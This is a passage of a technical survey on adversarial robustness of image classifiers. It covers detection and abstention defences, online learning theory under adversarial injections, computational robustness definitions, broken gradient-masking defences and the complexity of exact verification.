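A fixed attack searches for a change that makes the classifier output a wrong label, and ignores the detector. The altered images may share other features, such as unusual values inside the network, that a detector can learn to recognise. In that case, the detector's success shows only that it recognises images from that attack. An adaptive attacker searches for an image that both gets a wrong label and passes the detector as clean.

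Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten detection methods in 2017. Tramèr writes that many of the detectors he audited had been completely broken, citing their work and a 2020 study of adaptive attacks that he wrote with Carlini and others. The vast majority of the papers in the audit had used only fixed attacks. A few had tried adaptive attacks, but these were probably too weak to come near the worst case.

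Fixed attacks can also mislead testers about classifiers that always answer. The second entry on RobustBench is the first entry's network with an added operation that suppresses small variations in its internal values. Under AutoAttack, this operation seems to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%, but an attack adapted to it lowers accuracy to 73.10%, below the original network's score. Adding the operation to another network seems to raise its score from 71.07% to 72.08%, but an adapted attack lowers it to 68.94%. Bunzel relies on the AutoAttack figures and still calls the 75.28% model the most robust.

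### Coupled rejection

A simple way to add refusals is to refuse when the network's confidence, the probability it assigns to its chosen label, is low. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Two Coupled Rejection Metrics Can Tell Adversarial Examples Apart*, note that an adversarially trained network labels more than half of all attacked CIFAR-10 images correctly, so refusing every attacked image would throw away those correct answers. They therefore try to refuse images that the network mislabels, whether attacked or not.

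Their method relies on what they call true confidence, the probability that the network assigns to the correct label. When a network's confidence is above one half and its label is right, the true confidence is also above one half. If the label is wrong, the correct label has at most the remaining probability, which is below one half. Knowing the true confidence would therefore be enough to separate right answers from wrong ones.

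Nobody knows the true confidence of a new image, so Pang and colleagues train a small additional network to estimate the ratio of true confidence to confidence. Multiplying the estimate by the confidence gives the rectified confidence. Suppose the confidence is 0.6 and the estimated ratio is off by at most 0.1:

- If the label is right, the ratio is 1, the estimate is at least 0.9, and the rectified confidence is at least 0.54.
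- If the label is wrong, the true confidence is at most 0.4. The error in the estimate adds at most 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, so the rectified confidence is at most 0.46.

A threshold of one half separates the two cases. In general, if the estimate is off by at most ξ/2, this threshold works for every image with confidence above 1/(2 − ξ). The two measures are the coupled metrics in the title.

The proof assumes that the estimate is accurate on attacked images, and an adaptive attacker will look for images on which it isn't. The user can't check whether the estimate is accurate, because that requires the correct label. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that only some inputs meet the conditions. In one experiment, about half of the attacked images did.

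Their main tests use the rectified confidence alone, with the threshold set so that the classifier refuses at most 5% of the images it labels correctly. The score is the accuracy on the images it still answers, which differs from robust accuracy with abstention. For example, one adversarially trained network labelled 53.58% of attacked images correctly without refusals, and refusing by plain confidence raised the score to 57.23%. Out of every 100 attacked images, refusals removed about 3 of the 54 correct labels and 8 of the 46 wrong ones, leaving 38 wrong labels. Refusing by the true confidence instead would have raised the score to 88.75%.

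Rectified confidence achieved only a little of that potential gain. In the main comparison at 8/255, under an attack aimed only at the classifier, it scored 58.21%, against 57.30% for plain confidence. At 16/255 the scores were 35.32% and 34.77%. Five detectors based on statistics of the network's internal values scored 52.7% to 54.9% at 8/255, worse than plain confidence. Three of those statistics came from detectors in Tramèr's audit.

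A detector's score also depends heavily on the attack. Under AutoAttack, rectified confidence raised accuracy from 48.62% to 84.32%. Under another standard attack, accuracy with refusals was 54.08%. Pang and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original image whenever it fails. The detector then has to separate altered images with wrong labels from unaltered images with correct labels, which is far easier than separating two groups of altered images.

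They also ran adaptive attacks on the classifier and the refusal rule together. An ℓ2 change of 0.87 was enough to get a wrong label, but a change of 3.28 was needed to get a wrong label that the rule would accept. That is more than a factor of two, but an attack counted as successful only if the image's rectified confidence was above the median for the training set. A classifier with that threshold would refuse about half of ordinary images like those in the training set.

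### Should refusing a barely changed image count as safe?

Tramèr's theorems hold only if every refusal of an altered image counts as safe, which makes sense where a refusal does little harm. Chen and colleagues object that if the classifier refuses a slightly altered "60" sign, a car's computer may be unable to choose an action and a person may have to step in. They propose stratified rejection, in which refusing a clean image carries the same penalty as a wrong label, and the penalty for refusing can fall but not rise as the change to the image grows.

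Chen and colleagues use two kinds of loss for refusals. With a step loss, a refusal counts as a full error if the change to the image is at most some fraction of the budget, and as safe if the change is larger. With a ramp loss, refusing a change of size *r* counts as (1 − r/ε)ᵗ of an error, where ε is the budget and *t* is chosen in advance. If *t* is 2, refusing an image altered by half the budget counts as a quarter of an error. The total robust loss is the average, over all images, of the largest loss an attacker can cause. Since the right loss for refusals differs between applications, they recommend reporting results for a range of them.

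Their own defence, CPR, is an approximate boundary rule. It labels the image, takes a fixed number of small steps towards an image with a different label, and refuses if the label changes along the way. On CIFAR-10 it takes ten steps within a radius of 0.0055, or about 1.4/255. They chose this radius so that CPR would refuse about 5% of the clean images it labels correctly. Each step requires running the network forwards and backwards, so an answer takes many times more computation than usual.

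Chen and colleagues designed attacks against every defence they tested, trying to make it either output a wrong label or abstain, and they counted the worst outcome. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, CPR's robust accuracy with abstention was 71.1% under the standard AutoAttack and 62.9% under their best adaptive attack.

The table gives the total robust loss at the budgets used in training, 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The confidence threshold and CPR use networks trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. CCAT is the confidence-based defence from the previous section.

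| Images | Defence | Refusals safe after any change | Refusals count as errors up to 5% of the budget | Ramp cost, t = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CCAT | 16.8% | 92.6% | 94.5% |
| MNIST | Confidence threshold | 6.0% | 6.1% | 7.5% |
| MNIST | Rectified confidence | 8.8% | 8.8% | 10.7% |
| MNIST | CPR | 4.2% | 4.2% | 13.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | CCAT | 72.3% | 100% | 98.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | Confidence threshold | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.3% |
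| CIFAR-10 | Rectified confidence | 51.2% | 51.3% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | CPR | 42.9% | 42.9% | 43.8% |

CCAT's loss on MNIST rises from 16.8% to 92.6% once refusing an image with a tiny change (up to 5% of the attack budget) counts as an error. Its CIFAR-10 result looks even worse, but 5% of the budget there is 0.4/255, less than one step of a stored pixel value, so an attacker who has to submit an ordinary image file couldn't make such a change. On MNIST, 5% of the budget allows three whole steps.

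Chen and colleagues found that rectified confidence did slightly worse than a plain confidence threshold on CIFAR-10, whereas Pang and colleagues had found it slightly better. The two teams used different scores and training methods, and Chen and colleagues measured robustness on only 1,000 images, so a difference of about one point may be due to chance. Neither result suggests that either method has a large advantage over the other.

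CPR reduced the loss on CIFAR-10 by about seven points compared with a confidence threshold. Its robust accuracy with abstention was 57.1% at 8/255. By the copying rule, this implies a classifier with 57.1% robust accuracy at 4/255. Tramèr gives about 79% as the best known result at 4/255, so CPR's claim is easy to believe, unlike most of those he audited. At 16/255, CPR's robust accuracy with abstention was 21.9%, compared with 15.1% for a confidence threshold.

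An ideal boundary rule could do much better. The first entry on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255. If that result is close to the true worst case, adding the rule would give 73.71% robust accuracy with abstention at 16/255. CPR started from weaker networks and searched a much smaller radius. Even a perfect search of the full 8/255 would mean refusing about 20% of clean images that the network labels correctly.

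On MNIST, the ranking depends on how refusals are penalized. CPR has the lowest loss if refusals are safe, but with a ramp penalty it does worse than a confidence threshold, because it refuses heavily altered digits that other methods label correctly. Chen and colleagues also test counting every refusal within the budget as an error, as it would be for a system that must answer. CPR's robust accuracy then falls from 95.8% to at most 0.4% on MNIST, where an attacker can force a refusal on almost every image, and from 57.1% to at most 45.9% on CIFAR-10. The TRADES classifier in Tramèr's audit, which could not refuse, labelled 94% of MNIST images correctly at a slightly smaller budget of 0.25.

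## What happens when the attacker may submit any input?

A perturbation budget models attackers who slightly change a genuine input. Spammers trying to get explicit pictures past a filter have no reason to keep their changes small. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) mentions spammers who cover part of the image with a large coloured rectangle.

When nothing limits how much an attacker may change an input, the original input's label is no longer a useful standard for judging the output. An attacker could replace a stop sign with a real speed-limit sign, and "stop" would then be the wrong answer. Research on such attackers therefore mostly uses the error-region definition, under which an attack succeeds if the classifier mislabels the input the attacker submits.

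### A threshold on a line

Suppose every input is a number between 0 and 1, and the true rule labels it "low" if it is below some threshold *t* and "high" otherwise. A learner (a program that updates its classifier as it goes) doesn't know *t*. In each round it receives an input, outputs a label and then finds out the correct one. The learner knows the label of every input except those in the undecided interval, which lies between the largest input known to be low and the smallest known to be high.

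The attacker submits the midpoint of the undecided interval, where both labels are still possible. If the learner outputs "low", the correct label is "high", and vice versa. Each round halves the interval, and the attacker then submits the new midpoint. After 1,000 rounds, a learner that must answer has made 1,000 mistakes, and some threshold still fits all the correct labels. If the learner is deterministic, the attacker can also fix the threshold before the game by simulating the learner and picking a threshold that makes every answer wrong. A learner that guesses at random does better, but it is still wrong in half the rounds on average if the attacker also draws the threshold at random.

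A learner that refuses every input inside the undecided interval never makes a mistake, because it answers only where it is certain. But it will refuse some genuine inputs, meaning those that come from a fixed probability distribution and not from the attacker. *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention* (Goel, Hanneke and colleagues, 2023) shows that it refuses very few of these.

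Suppose *k* genuine inputs have already arrived and another arrives. The learner refuses the new input only if no earlier input lies between it and the threshold *t*. A refused input must therefore be the closest of the *k* + 1 genuine inputs to *t* from below or from above, and at most two inputs meet that condition. Since all *k* + 1 come from the same distribution, the newest is as likely as any other to be one of those two, so the chance of a refusal is at most 2/(*k* + 1).

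For the first input this bound exceeds 1, so we use 1 instead. The expected number of refusals among 1,000 genuine inputs is then at most

1 + 2/2 + 2/3 + … + 2/1000 ≈ 14.

For *T* inputs, the total is roughly 2 ln *T*. The attacker can't raise this total by injecting more inputs, because each one arrives with its correct label and can only shrink the undecided interval. This holds even if the attacker decides when the genuine inputs arrive, since the argument depends only on their values.

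The attacker can still cause a refusal in every injected round by continuing to submit midpoints. Abstention replaces an unlimited number of wrong labels with an unlimited number of refusals, and the result looks good because a refusal counts as an error only when the input is genuine.

### VC dimension and Littlestone dimension

Two numbers describe how hard a class of classifiers is to learn, and thresholds show how far apart they can be.

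The class shatters a set of inputs if it can label them in every possible way, and its VC dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. Thresholds have VC dimension 1 because they can label any single number low or high, but no threshold labels the smaller of two numbers high and the larger one low. When all inputs are random, a learner's mistakes grow roughly in proportion to both the VC dimension *d* and the logarithm of the number of rounds.

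The Littlestone dimension is the largest number of rounds for which the attacker can keep both labels possible, whatever the earlier labels were. The attacker sees those labels before choosing each input. For thresholds the dimension is infinite, because every interval has a midpoint. If *t* had only 2²⁰ possible values (about a million), the dimension would be 20. The attacker can force a number of mistakes proportional to the Littlestone dimension, and the best learner makes no more than that.

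A class with a small VC dimension may be easy to learn from random inputs but impossible to learn when an attacker chooses the inputs. Letting the learner abstain can close much of this gap, though most classes require a subtler rule than abstaining whenever the learner is uncertain.

### Judging a whole batch

Suppose the true rule labels a number "positive" if it lies in some unknown interval and "negative" otherwise. If all the training inputs are negative, the positive interval could lie in any gap between neighbouring training inputs. The label of every new input is then uncertain, so a learner that refuses to label uncertain inputs refuses every new input.

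Goldwasser and colleagues avoid this by letting the learner see all the unlabeled test inputs before it decides which to refuse. In this example, it can refuse the test inputs in any gap that contains more than *k* of them, and answer "negative" in all the other gaps. The positive interval fits inside a single gap, so the learner makes at most *k* mistakes.

Their general algorithm, Rejectron, works for any class of finite VC dimension. The learner trains on *n* genuine labelled inputs. Another *n* genuine inputs then form a test set, and an attacker who knows everything about the learner replaces as many of them as they like with anything they like. The true rule must belong to the class, and it still determines the correct labels. The algorithm has three steps:

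1. Fit a classifier *h* to the training data.
2. Search the class for a classifier *c* that agrees with *h* on every training input, but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test inputs, not counting those already refused.
3. If there is one, refuse every input on which *c* and *h* disagree, and go back to step 2. Otherwise stop, and label the remaining inputs with *h*.

When the algorithm stops, *h* mislabels at most a fraction ε of the test inputs. The true rule agrees with *h* on the training data, so if *h* mislabeled more than that, the true rule would qualify as *c* and the search would continue.

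The algorithm also refuses few genuine inputs. Each pass refuses more than a share ε of the test set, so there are fewer than 1/ε passes, which limits how complicated the refused region can be. Because the region is fairly simple and contains none of the *n* random training inputs, it probably contains few other genuine inputs. The share of genuine inputs refused is at most of order *d*/(*n*ε), ignoring logarithms. Lowering ε means fewer mistakes but more refusals, and the bounds on mistakes and refusals are equal when ε is about √(*d*/*n*).

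With *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, the theorem guarantees with 99% probability that each rate is at most about 6%. The corresponding guarantee without an attacker is about 0.4%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes the square root is unavoidable in separate bounds on mistakes on the test inputs and refusals of genuine inputs.

The algorithm needs the unlabelled test inputs because an attacker can repeat a successful attack. If a classifier fixed in advance accepts even one input that it mislabels, the attacker can fill the whole test set with copies of that input. In a batch, the copies are easy to notice because they cluster where there are no training data. A sign reader can't wait for a batch because it has to act on each image as it arrives, but the operator of an image filter might run the algorithm once a day and remove pictures afterwards.

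Each search in step 2 can run an ordinary training routine on the training data together with test inputs whose labels have been flipped. The proof assumes that this routine always finds the best fit, which is intractable for many classes of classifiers. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), the computational difficulty of learning in this model lies between that of learning from correct labels and that of learning from labels with arbitrary errors. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an efficient algorithm for halfspaces, which are classifiers with a single flat boundary. Its learner may query the labels of inputs it chooses before it receives the test set.

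### Judging one input at a time

Goel and colleagues study the adversarial injection model, in which a learner receives inputs one at a time instead of in a batch. In each of *T* rounds, the attacker either lets a genuine input through or injects an input of their choice, and the learner never finds out which. The learner outputs a label or refuses, and then sees the correct label. A wrong label always counts as an error, but a refusal counts only if the input was genuine.

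The learner sometimes does better by risking a mistake than by waiting for certainty. In the interval example, it can answer "negative" whenever the nearest known inputs on both sides are negative. It will be wrong at most once, because the mistake shows where the positive interval is.

Goel and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm for every class of finite VC dimension, assuming the distribution of genuine inputs is known. Let *V* be the set of classifiers that fit the labels seen so far, and let ρₖ(V) be the probability that *V* shatters *k* fresh genuine inputs. This probability measures how much uncertainty remains. For each new input, the learner calculates what ρₖ would be under each possible label. If both values are at least 60% of the current one, it refuses to label the input. Otherwise it outputs the label with the higher value. If that label is wrong, ρₖ falls by more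 than 40%, which can happen only a limited number of times before ρₖ is negligible.

The learner starts with *k* = *d* and lowers *k* each time ρₖ becomes negligible. It seldom refuses a genuine input, because ρₖ can stay large under both labels only if the input forms shattered sets of size *k* + 1 with many sets of *k* other inputs, and shattered sets of that size are already rare by the time the learner reaches *k*. The learner makes at most about *d*² log *T* mistakes and refuses at most 6*d* genuine inputs in expectation.

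Blanchard, Edelman and colleagues (2026), in *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections*, removed a factor of *d* by tracking all set sizes at once. Their learner uses the weighted sum

Θ(V) = ρ₀(V) + βρ₁(V) + β²ρ₂(V) + … + βᵈρ_d(V),

where ρ₀ is 1 as long as some classifier fits the labels. It refuses if more than three quarters of Θ would remain under either label, and otherwise outputs the label that would leave more. Every mistake then multiplies Θ by at most 3/4. Since Θ starts no higher than (1 + β)ᵈ and never falls below 1, the number of mistakes is at most

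*d* log(1 + β) / log(4/3).

The probability of refusing a genuine input is at most 2/β in each round. Setting β = *T* gives at most two expected refusals in total. With *d* = 10 and a million rounds, there are at most about 480 mistakes, no matter how many of the inputs the attacker injects.

Knowing the distribution is a strong assumption, because the learner needs exact probabilities for events that may be extremely rare. Edelman and Goel (2026) note in *Reliable Abstention under Adversarial Injections* that the straightforward way to estimate them would require a number of samples that grows as *T* to a power proportional to *d*. For *d* = 10 and *T* = one million rounds, nobody could collect that many.

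### When the learner doesn't know the distribution

Edelman and Goel prove that this knowledge can make a very large difference even for a class of VC dimension 1. The inputs in their example are the nodes of a tree, and the true rule labels a node positive if it lies on one hidden path from the root to a leaf. No two nodes can be shattered, because two nodes on different branches can't both be positive, and when one node is above another, the lower one can't be positive unless the upper one is too.

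In one example, a million rounds are divided into 1,000 blocks of 1,000. The inputs in each block are random children of one node on the hidden path. Exactly one of that node's 1,000 children is positive, and the next block uses the positive child's children. The attacker picks one block at random to be genuine and injects all the others. The blocks look alike, so the learner can't tell which is genuine.

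Each time the learner refuses, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the input was genuine and the refusal counts as an error. If the positive child has not yet appeared and the learner answers "negative" for a new child, there is at least a 1 in 1,000 chance that this child is the positive one. Either choice adds about a thousandth to the expected number of errors, and the learner faces this choice in a constant fraction of the million rounds. The total is of order 1,000 errors, or √*T* in general. A learner that knew the distribution would make a number of errors proportional to log *T*, where log *T* is about 14 in this example.

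This lower bound holds for some classes of VC dimension 1 but not all. The threshold learner, for example, makes no mistakes and refuses only about 2 ln *T* genuine inputs, without any knowledge of the distribution. But no algorithm that works for all such classes can do better than √*T*.

A learner also can't avoid the problem by accepting more errors of one kind. *Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) proves that for some class of VC dimension 1 and any α between 0 and 1, every learner will, on average over *T* rounds, either make at least on the order of *T*^α mistakes or refuse at least on the order of *T*^(1−α) genuine inputs. Over a million rounds, a learner that averages well below 100 mistakes will refuse thousands of genuine inputs on average.

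Yu and Blanchard also gave the first algorithm that works for every class of finite VC dimension without knowing the distribution. Both kinds of error grow as *T*^(3/4). Nine months later, Blanchard and colleagues reduced the combined error to order √(*dT*) and proved that no algorithm can improve on this for all classes. Both results assume an oblivious attacker, who fixes all the injected inputs in advance.

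An adaptive attacker, who reacts to earlier rounds, is harder to handle. Blanchard and colleagues obtain nearly the same dependence on *T* for classes with additional structure, including linear classifiers. However, their bound on refusals for linear classifiers with *p* input features contains a factor of *p*⁵. With ten features, that factor is 100,000, and at the balanced setting the bound is uninformative until there are more than 10 billion rounds. It appears to be still open whether every class of finite VC dimension can be learned against adaptive attackers without knowing the distribution.

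In practice, the learner may also not receive the correct label after it refuses. The threshold learner begins by refusing everything, so it would never receive a label and never start making predictions. The algorithms for a known distribution still work, because they need labels only after mistakes. For an unknown distribution and an oblivious attacker, Blanchard and colleagues show that hiding these labels adds only a constant factor and a term of order *d* log³ *T*.

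### Arbitrary labels

All these results assume that some classifier in the class gets every label right, including those of injected inputs, but real labels contain errors and some inputs are ambiguous. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) drops the assumption and lets the attacker choose every label. It compares the learner's mistakes with those of the best single classifier in the class.

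The method uses brackets, which are pairs of classifiers where one outputs "positive" wherever the other does and possibly elsewhere. A bracket outputs their shared label where the two agree and refuses where they differ. On the line, thresholds of 0.49 and 0.50 form a bracket that refuses only inputs between those values. It encloses every threshold in that range, so if one of them is the true rule, every label the bracket outputs is correct.

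Montasser's learner divides time into periods. At the start of each period, it uses the inputs seen so far, including injected ones, to build a finite collection of brackets that encloses every classifier in the class. Each bracket refuses to label only a tiny share of those inputs. In each round, the learner picks a bracket at random and follows it, then lowers the probability of picking any bracket that gave a wrong label, with no penalty for refusing.

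For suitable classes, the learner makes on the order of *T*^(2/3) more mistakes than the best classifier and refuses on the order of *T*^(2/3) genuine inputs. If the labels follow a rule in the class, both numbers fall to about √*T*. These bounds hold against adaptive attackers and apply to halfspaces and neural networks whose units output only 0 or 1.

This guarantee can be weak because it compares the learner with the best classifier. If the attacker injects half the inputs and labels them by tossing a coin, every classifier that always answers is wrong on about a quarter of all rounds, and the theorem allows the learner to be wrong about as often. Montasser also proves a stricter version that compares the learner with the best classifier only on the rounds the learner answered.

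The table summarises the main rates for general classes. It omits constants and most logarithmic factors, and the last row also omits factors that depend on the class.

| Distribution known? | Labels | Attacker | Mistakes | Genuine inputs refused | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Follow a rule in the class | Adaptive | *d*² log *T* | *d* | Goel and colleagues |
| Yes | Follow a rule in the class | Adaptive | *d* log *T* | At most 2 | Blanchard and colleagues |
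| No | Follow a rule in the class | Oblivious | *T*^(3/4) | *d*² *T*^(3/4) | Yu and Blanchard |
| No | Follow a rule in the class | Oblivious | √(*dT*) | √(*dT*) | Blanchard and colleagues |
| No | Arbitrary | Adaptive | *T*^(2/3) above the best classifier | *T*^(2/3) | Montasser |

### Is it free to refuse an injected input?

Every rate in the table depends on not counting refusals of injected inputs. Yu and Blanchard call this assumption "essentially necessary" when the attacker may inject a large share of the inputs, and the threshold example shows why. Suppose a mistake adds 1 to the learner's loss and any refusal adds 0.1. If the attacker draws the threshold at random and submits midpoints, the learner can either refuse and lose 0.1, or guess and lose 0.5 on average. A thousand injected inputs therefore add at least 100 to its expected loss, which grows in proportion to the number of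 injections.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, work out what a learner can guarantee when every refusal has a fixed cost α. They return to the batch setting. Among all classifiers that fit the training data, some would make the learner's answers look worse than others. Their algorithm chooses refusals that minimise the loss under the worst of these classifiers. If the attacker replaces a share γ of the test inputs, the average loss is at most about

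αγ + 2*d* log₂(2*n*)/*n*.

With *d* = 10 and *n* = 100,000, the second term is about 0.4%. If the attacker replaces 30% of the inputs and a refusal counts a tenth as much as a mistake, the loss is at most about 3.4%. This guarantee is almost as good as if the learner knew which inputs the attacker had replaced and refused only those. If refusals count as much as mistakes, the bound rises to about 30.4%. The option to abstain then gives no advantage, since a classifier that always answers would at worst mislabel all the replaced inputs and so has roughly the same guarantee.

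The assumption that refusals are harmless fits some systems. Blanchard and colleagues describe a processor that predicts which branch a program will take and starts working on it early. If it makes no prediction, it waits, as a processor without this feature would, so an attacker who makes it wait on injected inputs gains nothing over ordinary execution. Goel and colleagues describe a self-driving car that hands control to the driver when it meets an unfamiliar sign. Refusal clearly has a drawback there, and an attacker may provoke it on purpose.

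### Attackers who move freely in a random direction

*On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2020) studies an attacker who changes an image's features, which are the numbers a neural network computes from the image and its last layer uses to pick a label. A tiny change to the image can move the features a long way. The attacker can move them any distance, but only along a random line or, more generally, within a random subspace. The image's true label stays the same.

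A classifier that must always output a label is provably vulnerable to an attacker who may submit any input, however well separated the classes are. The classifier labels every point in an enormous ball around all the data, so with two or more classes, at least one class occupies no more than half of the ball's volume. A random point in the ball therefore has a chance of about one half or more of having a different label from an input in that class. The ball is so large that the input lies practically at its centre, so the attacker can reach such a point by moving far enough in a random direction. With ten classes, the smallest occupies at most a tenth of the ball, and the same attack succeeds against inputs from that class about 90% of the time.

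An abstaining classifier can leave most of the space unlabelled. The one that Balcan and colleagues propose finds the nearest training example and copies its label if the distance is below a limit τ. Otherwise it refuses. To get a wrong label, the attacker's line must pass within τ of a training example from another class. If all such examples are at least a distance *r* away, this becomes extremely unlikely in a space with many dimensions. For *m* training examples, *N* feature dimensions and a single random line, the probability is at most about

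*m* (*c*τ/*r*)^(*N*−1),

where *c* is a constant. With 50,000 examples, 512 dimensions and *c*τ/*r* = ½, it is below 10⁻¹⁴⁸. The guarantee weakens as the attacker's subspace gains dimensions, and an attacker who can move in every direction always wins.

Robustness is possible here only with abstention, because the classifier doesn't know which line the attacker moves the features along. The copying rule turns any robust abstaining classifier into a non-abstaining one that is robust at half the budget, but it can't remove the need for abstention here, even though half of an unlimited distance is still unlimited. To apply the rule, the classifier would have to search for an accepted input along the attacker's line. If it knew that line, it could follow it back to the original features and always answer correctly.

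Balcan and colleagues tested the idea on CIFAR-10, using 512 features and one random line per image, and calculated the best attack exactly. An ordinary linear classifier mislabelled 5.6% of clean images and 100% of attacked ones. With one setting of the nearest-example rule, the attacker obtained a wrong label for 4.8% of images, and the classifier refused 3.3% of clean ones. If refusals of clean images count as errors, as they do in robust risk with abstention, the total is at most about 8%. The result depended heavily on how the network had learned its features. When it learned them without labels, the attacker obtained a wrong label for only 3.1% of images under the same setting, but the classifier refused 49.9% of clean ones.

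These figures apply only to attackers who can't choose their direction. Balcan and colleagues suggest that changes in brightness, contrast or rotation may behave somewhat like random directions, and they extend the proof to directions that are not fully random, as long as no direction is far more likely than the others. The theorem does not cover an attacker who knows the network and can search for a change to the image that moves its features towards a chosen class.

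## What is the difference between no attack existing and no attack being found?

Most of the guarantees so far hold however much computing power the attacker has. Cryptographers usually accept that someone with unlimited time could break a cipher, and require only that nobody with realistic resources can. Garg and colleagues apply the same standard to classifiers, using a definition in the form of a game.

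### The security game

A defender plays against an attacker with a perturbation budget *b*:

1. The defender draws training examples at random and trains a classifier *h* on them.
2. The defender draws a new input *x* with true label *y* and gives both to the attacker.
3. The attacker may query *h* on any inputs and draw further examples. They then submit an input x′, which may be *x* itself.
4. If x′ = x, the attacker wins if h(x) ≠ y. If x′ ≠ x, the attacker wins if x′ is within distance *b* of *x*, h(x′) ≠ y and h(x′) ≠ ⊥.

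The classifier cannot abstain by outputting ⊥, so the attacker wins by causing any wrong label within the budget. The attacker acts only after training, so the game doesn't cover tampering with the training data.

The risk against a class of attackers 𝒜 is the highest probability of winning that any attacker in the class can achieve:

Risk against 𝒜 = sup over A in 𝒜 of Pr[A wins]

Changing the class gives three different kinds of risk:

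| Attackers in the class | What the formula gives |
|---|---|
| Only the one who always submits *x* unchanged | Ordinary risk |
| All attackers with budget *b* and limited computing power | Computational risk |
| All attackers with budget *b* | Information-theoretic risk (robust risk) |

Each class contains the one above it, so the risk can only grow from row to row. Suppose a classifier mislabels 5% of clean inputs, and a harmful change exists for another 40%, but attackers with limited computing power can find one for only 1% of inputs. The three risks are then 5%, 6% and 45%. Proving that attacks don't exist could not establish a risk below 45% for this classifier, even though attackers with limited computing power could not push it above 6%.

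"Limited computing power" needs a precise definition. Garg and colleagues consider a family of problems whose inputs have growing length *n*. They call the classifiers computationally robust with risk at most *R* if the risk from attackers of any polynomial size is at most R(n) plus a negligible term, one that shrinks faster than 1/*n*ᵏ for every *k*. For a single classifier of 32-by-32 pixel photographs, *n* is fixed, so limiting attackers to polynomial size excludes none of them. A claim about a real system therefore needs concrete numbers, for example that no attacker who runs the network fewer than 2⁸⁰ times succeeds more than 6% of the time.

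The definition also covers attack programs that nobody has written. If one sticker pattern fooled a fixed classifier on most inputs, a short program containing that pattern would count even if nobody knew how to find it.

Garg and colleagues point out that claims of computational robustness are falsifiable, provided that training and drawing examples take only polynomial time. Anyone with a successful attack can disprove such a claim by playing the game repeatedly and winning more often than the claim allows. A failed attack doesn't prove the claim, because one attacker's failure shows little about how others would do.

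### Three kinds of evidence

A certificate rules out every attack within a stated budget on a given input. A reduction leaves open whether attacks exist, but proves that anyone who could find them could also solve a problem researchers believe to be intractable, such as forging a digital signature. Most published defences have neither, and their developers report only that the classifier survived the attacks they tried.

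| Evidence | What it supports | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | No attack exists within the budget on this input | An error in the proof or in the program that computes it |
| Reduction to a hard problem | Attackers with limited computing power rarely succeed | An efficient algorithm for the hard problem |
| Survival of known attacks | These particular attacks fail | A better attack |

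### Defences that only hid the gradient

An attacker who knows a network usually searches for adversarial examples using the network's gradient, which measures how a tiny change in each pixel value would affect the network's error. The attacker changes the image slightly in the direction that increases the error fastest, recomputes the gradient and repeats, often hundreds of times.

A defence can disrupt this search without removing any adversarial examples. Suppose it rounds every brightness value to a multiple of 16 before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel rarely alters the rounded value, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and the search gets stuck. But the attacker can ignore the rounding step when computing the gradient, while still using it to compute the output. This gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps it still leads to an adversarial example.

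Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust against attackers with full knowledge of the system. Seven of them depended on hidden gradients. Some used operations without a useful gradient, and others transformed the input at random, which made each gradient unreliable. Others used chains of computation so long that the gradient shrank to nothing or grew uncontrollably.

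Athalye and colleagues found a way around each obstacle. Against random transformations, for example, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences. The seventh kept 55%, but only because imperfections in its implementation blocked an attack that would in theory reduce accuracy to zero. Adversarial training, which didn't hide gradients, kept 47% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of about 8/255.

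Before these attacks, the defences might have looked computationally robust, because adversarial examples existed and the standard methods couldn't find them. But nobody had shown that finding them was hard, only that one way of searching failed. Athalye and colleagues note that a defender has to rule out every method of attack, because an attacker needs only one that works.

They also listed five signs of hidden gradients:

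- One large step works better than many small ones.
- Attackers who can't see inside the network do better than those who can.
- Random search succeeds where the gradient fails.
- A larger budget doesn't help the attacker.
- Even an unlimited budget doesn't always lead to success.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list of signs of gradient obfuscation might not cover every case. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) say in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers nevertheless began to treat a defence with none of the signs as sound. Popovic and colleagues argue that the list isn't a conclusive test, especially for defences that add random noise inside the network.

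### What exact verification costs

The surest way to rule out attacks is to check every permitted change. For ReLU networks, deciding whether a harmful change exists is NP-complete. Marro and Lombardi prove this by building networks that evaluate logical formulas. An attacker can change such a network's label only by finding true-or-false values that satisfy the formula, which is a standard NP-complete problem. Proving that no harmful change exists is the complementary problem and is coNP-complete.

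Exact checks take a lot of computation even on the tiny networks that Marro and Lombardi tested. Their experiments took about 45,000 core-hours for roughly 41,000 combinations of image and network, or about one core-hour each. The solver still failed to find the exact distance to the nearest label change for 12% of the MNIST images and 16% of the CIFAR-10 images.

These results don't mean that networks are computationally robust, because fast attacks came close to the exact solver's results on the same networks. Proving that no attack exists can therefore be very slow even for networks where finding attacks is quick.

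Marro and Lombardi also prove that training for robustness is harder than attacking, at least in the worst case. An attacker needs to find only one change that alters the label, while a trainer needs to find parameters that keep the label the same under every change. This combination of "there is" and "for every" makes deciding whether such parameters exist Σ₂ᵖ-complete, even for a single input. Most complexity theorists believe such problems would remain intractable even if we could solve every NP problem instantly.

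Marro and Lombardi suggest that this asymmetry helps explain why attackers keep breaking new defences. This is plausible but has not been demonstrated. The theorem allows restrictions on the parameters. Without them, the trainer could immediately get a constant label by setting every weight to zero. We don't know whether real training problems resemble the hard cases.

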